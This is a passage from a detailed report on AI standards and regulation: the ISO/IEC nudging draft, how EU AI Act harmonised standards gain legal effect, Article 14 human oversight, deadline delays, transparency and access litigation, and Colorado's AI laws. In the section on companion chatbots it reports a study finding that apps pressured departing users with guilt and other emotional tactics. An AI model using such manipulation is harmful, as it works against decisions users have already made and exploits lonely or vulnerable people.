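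The second form can produce a nudge that nobody designed. Suppose the lender's app shows 1,000 customers the message "You could have €5,000 by tomorrow". Of the 100 who are overdrawn, 15 (15%) take out a loan, compared with 45 (5%) of the other 900. A system built to sell loans will learn to show the message to overdrawn customers, perhaps in the last days of the month when they are most anxious. No employee wrote that rule, and a manager who sees only the overall rate of 6% will not discover it.

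Panai edited the European project on nudging that preceded the ISO/IEC draft. In *Following the Fellows*, a StandICT.eu report on EU-funded standards work, he described a very high risk that general-purpose AI models would unintentionally nudge people against their own interests. He also mentioned a use of nudging outside online shopping, which is to push manual workers to perform faster.

### What the nudging draft asks of organisations

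ISO/IEC 25029 will contain guidelines and requirements for designing responsible AI-enhanced nudges, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging* adds that the document is for organisations that develop or use such nudges, and for bodies that protect consumers, workers and other individuals.

The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the best public view of the method. In the order of the headings, an organisation would:

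1. describe the AI system, its scope and its goals;
2. consider ethics in the design and look for nudges in the system;
3. examine how the system presents choices;
4. identify risks with people from several disciplines and consider future effects;
5. declare its AI-enhanced nudges and its strategy for them;
6. assess the ethical risks against a "threshold of ethical neutrality";
7. make a declaration of ethical neutrality;
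8. monitor the nudges and reduce any harm.

Searching for nudges may be the most valuable step, because an organisation cannot assess an influence it does not know about. The lender would have to compare who sees its loan message, and when, with who accepts the loan. The headings do not show which of these steps are compulsory, how an organisation should measure neutrality or whether an outside party would check the declaration.

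The draft's examples cover subscriptions, donations, privacy settings, account deletion, coupons, delivery costs and prices that depend on the customer's device. Some of these change what people pay, so SC 42 appears to use "nudge" more broadly than Thaler and Sunstein did. According to AI Standards Hub's *AI-enhanced Nudging*, the original European proposal was narrower in another way, because it excluded nudges that people build into systems with fixed rules, for which responsibility is direct. It would therefore have covered an AI system that suggests a different loan amount to each customer, but not a form that suggests €5,000 to everyone.

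The project has taken longer than planned. *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024) listed an extension of its schedule from 18 to 36 months and a clarification of its scope. The draft was open for comment in Germany until 7 September 2026, and the committee can still change it in response to the votes and comments.

### Where a nudge becomes manipulation

No heading in the draft mentions manipulation. The threshold of ethical neutrality seems to separate acceptable nudges from unacceptable ones. Ganapini and Panai's paper, which may explain what the threshold means, treats a nudge as neither good nor bad in itself. A nudge becomes a moral problem when it worsens other risks, for example because the person is a child, has little self-control or cannot understand the content. The organisation's aim is to keep the whole situation morally neutral by reducing such risks.

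This approach focuses on the people affected, which suits the lender's case because the same message is more dangerous for someone who is overdrawn. The approach's weakness is that "neutral" has no obvious measure. Ganapini and Panai avoid relying on one ethical theory, so two companies could place the same nudge on different sides of the threshold. Their framework was also untested when they published it. Neutrality is also an awkward standard for well-meant nudges, because a default that helps people save for retirement is supposed to do good.

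The EU AI Act sets a legal limit instead. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the sale and use of an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made;
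- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system need not use a deceptive technique. This ban is more relevant to the lender's app. An overdraft alone may not qualify as such a situation, since the Act's recitals give extreme poverty as an example.

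Article 5 requires significant harm, so it does not cover many objectionable nudges. If an app hides the cheaper delivery option from customers with expensive phones, each loses a few euros. An organisation might well conclude that this fails the draft's neutrality threshold, but a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. Consumer law may still prohibit it, though according to BSI's summary of the European proposal, existing EU rules are hard to enforce against subtle and widespread nudges.

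Conversely, a company could complete every step in 25029, declare its system neutral and still break the law, because a regulator would apply the conditions in Article 5 rather than the company's own threshold. This could happen even if the company did not intend the harm. The Estonian standards body EVS lists no directive or regulation for the European version of the draft, so nothing suggests that following it would give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

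### AI in the ergonomics standards

Like SC 42, ISO's ergonomics committee, ISO/TC 159, is concerned with how people use AI. It publishes the ISO 9241 series on interaction between people and systems. In that series, ISO/TR 9241-810 (2020) covers robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, including robots, vehicles, software agents, buildings that sense and respond to the people inside them, and interfaces that adapt to a user's behaviour or state of mind. It also discusses interaction with several such systems at once, and the effects on organisations and society.

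This Technical Report identifies design problems, but it predates today's chatbots. Designers can combine it with the general parts of the series, such as ISO 9241-210 on human-centred design, in which designers involve users throughout development and test designs with them.

ISO 9241-110 (2020) contains seven principles for interaction, including controllability and user engagement. Under the user engagement principle, a system should be inviting and motivate people to keep using it. That is sensible for tax software that people abandon halfway through a form, but a chatbot could take the principle too far and become hard for lonely people to leave.

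### Companion chatbots and human-like design

Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation longer, often out of curiosity or anger. The replies have the form of a nudge because the user can still leave, but they work against a decision the user has already made.

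ISO's June 2026 catalogue of SC 42 projects lists no title on companion chatbots, emotional reliance or human-like design. ISO's *New work items* (2026), which covers that month's proposals from all ISO committees, lists none either. The closest proposal was TS 26393, a Technical Specification from the health informatics committee on a "personalized behaviour coach" that uses generative AI. Such a coach might encourage someone to exercise, and people could come to depend on it, but the title does not indicate that the document will address dependence.

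Another subcommittee, SC 35, works on user interfaces and comes closer to human-like design. It has produced ISO/IEC 24216-1 on avatars, a project led by Japan according to ITSCJ (2026), the Japanese commission for IT standards. The standard's proposed scope included ethical and usability considerations (Genorma, 2024). SC 35 also has projects on representing emotions in software and on emotional interaction inside vehicles, the latter proposed in February 2026. The emotion projects cover how a system recognises or displays feelings, but not whether a chatbot should claim to have them.

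General documents may touch on some of this. The nudging draft defines terms for vulnerability and could apply to a chatbot that pressures people to stay, and SC 42 is preparing guidance on the risks of generative AI. But no ISO/IEC document listed by June 2026 was devoted to these questions:

- how to measure emotional reliance, and when it becomes harmful;
- whether a companion may express love, jealousy or distress, and how often it should remind people that it is a machine;
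- how it should respond when a user wants to leave or cut down;
- what protection children need;
- what a company owes to users who are attached to a companion that it changes or withdraws.

A developer can examine all of these in an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005, but has to set its own limits. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a financial reason to set them loosely. Some of Ganapini and Panai's suggestions for children's games would transfer easily, such as breaks, spending limits and a notice when the system is trying to influence the user.

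## How the EU AI Act uses standards

ISO/IEC standards let the organisation that uses them set most limits. The EU AI Act sets some of these limits itself for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading students and judging whether a person can repay a loan. AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, is also high-risk.

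In the earlier examples, the lender trains a credit model and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer. The retailer only uses its recruitment software, so it is a deployer, and the software's supplier is the provider. Providers have most of the duties. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system.

These articles are general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, with the law stating the essential requirements and European standards supplying the technical detail.

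### How a European standard gains legal effect

Article 40 of the Act relies on Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The process begins when the European Commission asks one of three recognised European standards organisations to write a standard. These are CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final text. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

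CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, as they do in SC 42. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, and the national members then normally hold a formal vote.

The European Commission monitors this work but does not write the text. In its February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, it reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. These observers explain the law and point out problems but cannot vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

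After publication, the Commission assesses the standard against the Act and its own standardisation request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This last criterion suits a standard on accuracy better than one on quality management, because Article 17, which covers quality management, is about how a company works.

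If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal through an implementing decision. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The citation creates the presumption of conformity for providers that follow the standard. To rebut it, a regulator has to show with evidence that the provider breaches the Act. A provider that doesn't follow a cited standard has to explain how its own methods meet each requirement. The presumption applies only "to the extent" that the standard covers the requirement. A provider that follows only part of a standard gets it only for what that part covers.

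Standards also affect who assesses high-risk biometric systems. Under Article 43, a provider of such a system can do its own assessment if it has fully applied cited standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Following a voluntary standard can therefore save these providers the cost and delay of an outside assessment. Providers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems assess their own systems whether or not they apply the standards.

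Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, but JTC 21's current drafts concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to help show that they comply, though it does not give them the presumption of conformity.

### Why an ISO/IEC standard does not qualify by itself

ISO and IEC are not among the three organisations that Regulation 1025/2012 recognises, and they do not draft standards at the Commission's request. An ISO/IEC text can still become a harmonised standard, because CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt a text in full. The European version then has to cover requirements of the Act, pass the Commission's assessment and be cited in the Official Journal.

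CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 12792 and 42001, but neither standard has completed the other steps required for a presumption of conformity with the Act. A company that follows EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 therefore does not gain that presumption.

The Commission could hardly cite a guidance text such as ISO/IEC 42105, because the presumption of conformity applies to systems that conform to a cited standard, and guidance sets no requirements to conform to. The Commission's checklist also conflicts with ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each organisation choose its own controls and risk limits, whereas a regulator needs companies with similar products to face similar requirements.

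### What happens if the standards do not arrive

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, if two conditions hold. First, the standards organisations have rejected the Commission's request for standards, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, no standards covering the requirements are cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission expects no such citation within a reasonable period.

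Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It could argue that the condition on deadlines is already met, because its 2023 request set a date of 30 April 2025, but it said it valued the consensus behind standards and preferred to help JTC 21 finish. It added that it might fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

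Guidance is quicker to produce, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. A provider that followed it would have a good argument that it had acted reasonably, but would still have to show that its system met the Act's requirements.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, dates the enquiry draft to 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July and had legal effect from 14 October, following Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

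EN 18286 applies to organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. It contains requirements and guidance on setting up, running and maintaining a management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

Article 17 lists thirteen things that the system must include, in the form of written policies, procedures and instructions. Among them are:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and changes to the system;
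- procedures for design, quality control, testing and validation;
- data management, from collection to retention;
- the risk management system that Article 9 requires;
- monitoring of the system after sale, and reporting of serious incidents;
- communication with authorities, customers and others;
- record-keeping, resources and a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff.

Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared six of the duties with it.

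| Article 17 duty | Nearest part of 42001, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | None |
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for processes, and controls that the organisation selects |
| Data management | Controls that the organisation selects |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
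| Reporting of serious incidents | None |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | None |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if customers want both texts. Its "none" is a little harsh, because 42001 requires a commitment to meet legal requirements, and one of its controls covers what an organisation must report to interested parties. But 42001 does not set out what EU law requires. Under Article 73, a provider generally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and at most ten if someone has died. A company with a 42001 certificate could have a good incident procedure with a 30-day limit and miss both deadlines.

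A company can exclude a product from the scope of its 42001 management system, but the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to include that system in its quality management system. Article 17 allows for the provider's size, so a company with ten employees can have simpler procedures than a multinational, as long as they protect people to the degree the Act requires.

### Why Europe wrote its own text

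European standards are supposed to use international ones where possible, and the Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, and had judged 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

In ISO/IEC 42001, risk can be good or bad and relates to the organisation's objectives, but the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

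Suppose the supplier of the recruitment software finds that the software ranks older applicants too low. The supplier scores this risk at 8, below its own limit of 9, and accepts it without further treatment. It could still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Article 9, however, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible. If adding older people's applications to the training data would largely correct the fault, the supplier could not refuse to add them merely because the score was under its limit.

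ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the Act less than the Commission's wording suggests. The standard requires an impact assessment, which starts from the people affected, and the Act, like the standard, leaves the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies that sell worldwide can fairly complain that they now need to follow two overlapping documents. But a company can conform to 42001 without doing everything Article 17 lists, so a regulator could not rely on 42001 to show that a provider had met that article's requirements.

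To comply with the AI Act, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse its document control, internal audits, training records and much of its risk work, and add procedures for the duties that the standard does not cover.

### What Annex ZA covers

A European standard written for an EU law normally ends with an annex that matches its clauses to the law's requirements. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA, which concerns Article 17. The presumption of conformity covers only the duties listed in the annex, so a provider should read it before relying on the standard.

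Above all, Annex ZA does not cover the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15. The lender might have a good procedure for testing accuracy, approved by the right managers and applied every month, and still have a model that is too inaccurate for Article 15. EN 18286 would help the lender show that it has a proper procedure, but not that the model is accurate enough.

The boundary is easy to miss because Article 17 refers to some of these duties. For example, it requires the quality management system to include the risk management system from Article 9. The lender can be presumed to have included that system without being presumed to have reduced the risks as Article 9 requires. The annex also does not cover the duties of deployers, such as the retailer's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people to oversee its software.

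The wording of Article 40 may not support a presumption for Article 17. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, the presumption for high-risk systems concerns the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which ends at Article 15, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard for Article 17, and the law firm Arthur Cox, in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026), interprets the October citation as giving a presumption for that article. A court would probably give weight to a formal Commission decision, but a provider facing a serious dispute should have a lawyer check the point against the current text.

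Banks that are subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law generally satisfy Article 17 by complying with those rules. They must still arrange risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting under the Act. If the lender is such a bank, it therefore needs EN 18286 mainly for those three subjects.

### The articles and their standards

The table lists each duty with the nearest ISO/IEC document and the European text. The last column shows the position on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's citation of EN 18286 took effect. EN 18286 was the first standard cited under the Act, so none of the others gave a presumption of conformity on that date.

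| Article | Provider's duty | Nearest ISO/IEC document | European standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the life cycle | 23894 | EN 18228 | Not cited |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | 5259 series on data quality | EN 18284 on data, EN 18283 on bias | Not cited |
| 11 | Prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date | 12792, in part | Not a separate subject of the request | Annex IV of the Act lists the contents |
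| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | 24970 | EN 18229-1 | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to use the system properly | 12792 | Unclear since the division of EN 18229 | Not cited |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | TS 8200, 42105 | EN 18229-3 | Draft, not cited |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 25059, and 24029 on neural networks | EN 18229-2, and EN 18282 on cybersecurity | Not cited |
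| 17 | Run a quality management system | 42001 | EN 18286 | Cited |

The nearest ISO/IEC standards are not equivalent to the Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that starts from an organisation's objectives, so it has the same problem as ISO/IEC 42001 with the concept of risk. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies information but does not require anyone to disclose it, whereas Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which must cover matters such as the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that may create risks and the measures for human oversight.

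EN 18229 began as one document, a "trustworthiness framework" covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 first split it into Part 1 (logging, transparency and human oversight) and Part 2 (accuracy and robustness). It later split Part 1, which now covers logging, and moved human oversight to a new Part 3.

Dividing the work into three texts means that a dispute about stop buttons no longer delays the text on logs. But the subjects depend on one another, since an overseer needs information from the system and investigators need a record of what the overseer did. The Commission will therefore have to check that the texts, finished at different times, are consistent.

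None of the three parts is about transparency. The Commission's request still includes it, so JTC 21 has to supply requirements for Article 13 somewhere. EN ISO/IEC 12792 could provide the vocabulary but not the requirements. A provider that wants to comment on the Article 13 text should ask its national standards body which draft now contains it.

### What Article 14 requires that 42105 only advises

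ISO/IEC 42105 is voluntary, but Article 14 of the AI Act, once it applies, binds the provider of every high-risk system. The provider must design the system, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

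The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

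For the recruitment software, the supplier would need to tell the retailer that the rankings are less reliable for older applicants. It would also need to let a recruiter move an applicant up the list and let someone suspend the software after a faulty update. Under Article 26, the retailer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a railway station, unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Such a specific rule would look out of place in an international guidance document, which has to suit countries with very different laws.

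EN 18229-3 is meant to turn the general duties into requirements that a provider can test. A provider can therefore claim to follow the standard and fail to meet it, which is not possible with ISO/IEC 42105. The committee can still change the draft, and the standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites a final version.

The hardest part to write is a test of whether a system can be "effectively" overseen. Checking that a stop button exists and works within a second would be reproducible, as the Commission's checklist requires, but would not show whether a recruiter notices a wrong ranking. A test with real recruiters and inserted errors would be more informative, but its results would vary with the people and their workload. The provider also controls the software but not the retailer's staffing. If EN 18229-3 covers only features of the system, a provider could meet every requirement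 and still sell software whose overseers accept most of its mistakes.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. A warning on the screen may satisfy it, but even the trained doctors in the earlier experiment followed wrong advice. A standard that required providers to measure how often typical users catch errors would make oversight more effective than one that required only a warning.

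### How late standards moved the deadlines

The Act originally applied most high-risk duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. CEN and CENELEC were already behind schedule on the standards by October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that their technical boards adopted an exceptional package of measures that month. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry vote could be published without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards by the fourth quarter of 2026, after the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin.

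On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the dates on which the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. According to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a note from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the Commission wanted the start of these duties to depend on the availability of standards and common specifications. Companies would have a transition period once these were in place. For Annex III systems, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027, even without standards.

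Tying the duties' start date to the completion of the standards would have guaranteed companies time to study them. But nobody could have planned for a date that depended on a committee's progress. The link would also have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to have their experts on JTC 21 slow the work, at least until the final date.

Parliament and Council chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley explains the change in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

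| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This was six days before the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply, so careful companies had already spent money preparing for the original date.

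Cooley describes the late standards as the main reason for the delay to the Annex III duties. According to the regulation's recitals, another reason was that member states were slow to set up the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, and both problems made compliance more burdensome than expected. Finished standards alone would therefore not have solved the problem for a biometrics company that needed a notified body in a country without one.

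Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, so the EU could have kept the old dates. Large companies could have paid lawyers and engineers to interpret Articles 9 to 15. Small companies would have found this much harder, and regulators in different countries might have accepted different interpretations. But job applicants and borrowers now have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection because standards committees missed their deadlines.

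The new date may still leave providers little time. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the draft on logging, which entered enquiry in May 2026, moves at the same pace, the Commission will cite it around late April or May 2027. Providers would then have about seven months to change how their systems record events. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but critical comments in the enquiry or a negative assessment by the Commission could use up all seven months.

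### Who writes the standards

Companies that will have to follow the Act can send experts to help write the standards for it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents of the meetings.

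The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in JTC 21, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. This evidence is weaker than it appears because "independent" experts can include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the group wants to know their clients. Counting experts also does not show who drafts the text or has time to attend every meeting.

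Other evidence suggests that companies do not fully control the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

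These groups have much less money than the companies. The EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year on average and ETUC €366,000, for standards work on all subjects, not only AI. The Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

It also argues, correctly, that the work needs people who know how companies build AI systems. It rejected rules like those for its own expert groups because experts would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers. That answers only part of the complaint, because CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer and clients without excluding anyone.

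In reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiries, in which anyone can comment through a national member. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. But their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) itself states that confidentiality rules cover every current project, and refers readers to national bodies for details.

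The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken real steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open.

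She publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her authority. The Commission has some influence over them because it writes the standardisation requests, pays part of the cost and decides which standards to cite. It could, for example, make a grant conditional on publishing the participants' affiliations.

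### Who may read them

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, so a company may have to pay to read a text that helps it comply with the law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on access to such texts on 5 March 2024, in a case often called Malamud after the founder of Public.Resource.Org. That organisation and another non-profit had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing them and overturned the refusal.

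The date of citation matters under the AI Act because, in the Commission's view, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Since October 2026, a job applicant in the EU has had a strong claim to see EN 18286 for free to find out what the maker of recruitment software should have done. The applicant has no such claim to the draft on human oversight.

The Commission also refuses access to minutes and other preparatory papers, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter to the Commission that the court did not decide whether the public interest could extend to such documents. The Commission's position makes some legal sense, since drafts create no presumption of conformity. But the minutes would show which companies asked for which changes, and once a standard has legal effect,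 the public can no longer easily influence it.

The judgment's effect on ISO and IEC is harder to determine because many harmonised standards reproduce their texts. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) explains in *Uncertainty in standardisation* that the Commission interprets the judgment as requiring free access to these standards too, without compensation for the standards bodies. On 27 September 2024 the Commission granted requests for access to international standards belonging to ISO and IEC, and the two organisations sued in December.

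According to the summary of *Case T-631/24* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, the applicants argue that the Commission should have consulted them before granting access. They also argue that it should have assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, and considered whether disclosure would damage international relations.

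The distinction between the two kinds of standard makes little difference to a company in the EU. If a harmonised standard consists of an ISO text with a European cover, the company has to read the ISO text to learn what the standard requires. The distinction still has some basis, because ISO and IEC write for the whole world and did not ask the EU to give their texts legal effect.

A later judgment weakens ISO and IEC's position but does not decide their case. A Dutch foundation had called on the national food and consumer safety authority to ensure that filter cigarettes comply with EU emission limits, which depend on measurement methods in ISO standards. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the Court of Justice held on 21 April 2026 that people must have free and effective access to international standards to which an EU directive refers. That case concerned standards named in the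 law itself. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems name no ISO/IEC standard, so the judgment does not make 42001 or 42105 free to read.

*Is it really all about the money*, a scholarly analysis of the 2024 judgment, points out that the European standards organisations rely on sales to finance their work. If free access reduces sales, someone else will have to pay for the secretariats and meetings. Governments could do so, but might then expect more influence over the text of the standards. Companies could pay more, but that would strengthen the corporate influence that Corporate Europe Observatory complained about.

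The dispute also gives ISO and IEC a reason to be wary of supplying texts for EU laws. A citation would bring an ISO/IEC standard more readers, but it might also oblige the Commission to provide the text for free. While that risk remains, separate European texts such as EN 18286 may suit ISO and IEC as well as the Commission, even though companies then have to follow two sets of documents.

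## How laws outside the EU use the ISO/IEC standards

Governments outside the EU use ISO/IEC standards more loosely than the EU, where a standard gains a defined legal effect once the Commission cites it. Two US states have passed laws that give a defence to companies that follow a recognised AI framework, and California requires the largest AI developers to explain how they take account of standards. India and Singapore adopt ISO/IEC texts as national standards, which buyers can write into contracts. Singapore is also trying to turn its own test methods into an ISO/IEC document.

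### Colorado's defence for companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001

In May 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad US state laws on AI. The law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It referred to ISO/IEC 42001 in two places.

One was the duty of deployers to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or an equivalent framework. Whether the programme was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the system's uses and the sensitivity of its data. If the retailer had left its recruitment software outside the scope of its management system, it could have held a valid 42001 certificate and still had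 an unreasonable programme.

The other was an affirmative defence for a company that had broken the law. The company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one the attorney general had designated. The law joined the NIST framework and 42001 with "and", so a company that followed only 42001 would have had to follow the NIST framework too, or argue that 42001 alone was equivalent.

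For example, a recruiter might have told the software's supplier that older applicants ranked too low. If the supplier corrected the fault and could prove that it followed both documents, it would have had a defence against the attorney general. If the attorney general had found the fault first, following 42001 would not have been enough. The defence also did not apply to other legal claims, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under existing discrimination law.

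This defence was never available in practice, although National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes it as "previously available". Legislators postponed the 2024 act from February to June 2026, and it then faced a federal lawsuit. The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 act will never take effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains.

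### What replaced it

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and names no AI standard. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. This requirement doesn't apply if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires at the start of 2030. A company gets the 60 days whether or not it follows a standard, so the act gives it no direct reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

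ISO/IEC documents can still help with the new duties. A developer must tell deployers about its system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and could use the taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 to organise this information. The developer must also give instructions for monitoring and, where applicable, "meaningful human review".

The act sets requirements for that review, which a guidance document such as ISO/IEC 42105 cannot do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". A recruiter who glances at the ranking and confirms it would not meet these requirements. People can request a review after an adverse decision, but the deployer has to provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable.

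Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use governance standards to demonstrate reasonable care. This is plausible because courts will divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases, and the act voids contract terms that shift a company's own liability to the other side. A developer with thorough ISO/IEC 42001 records could use them to argue that the deployer was mostly at fault, though a court could still decide that the records prove little.

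### Texas and the unnamed framework

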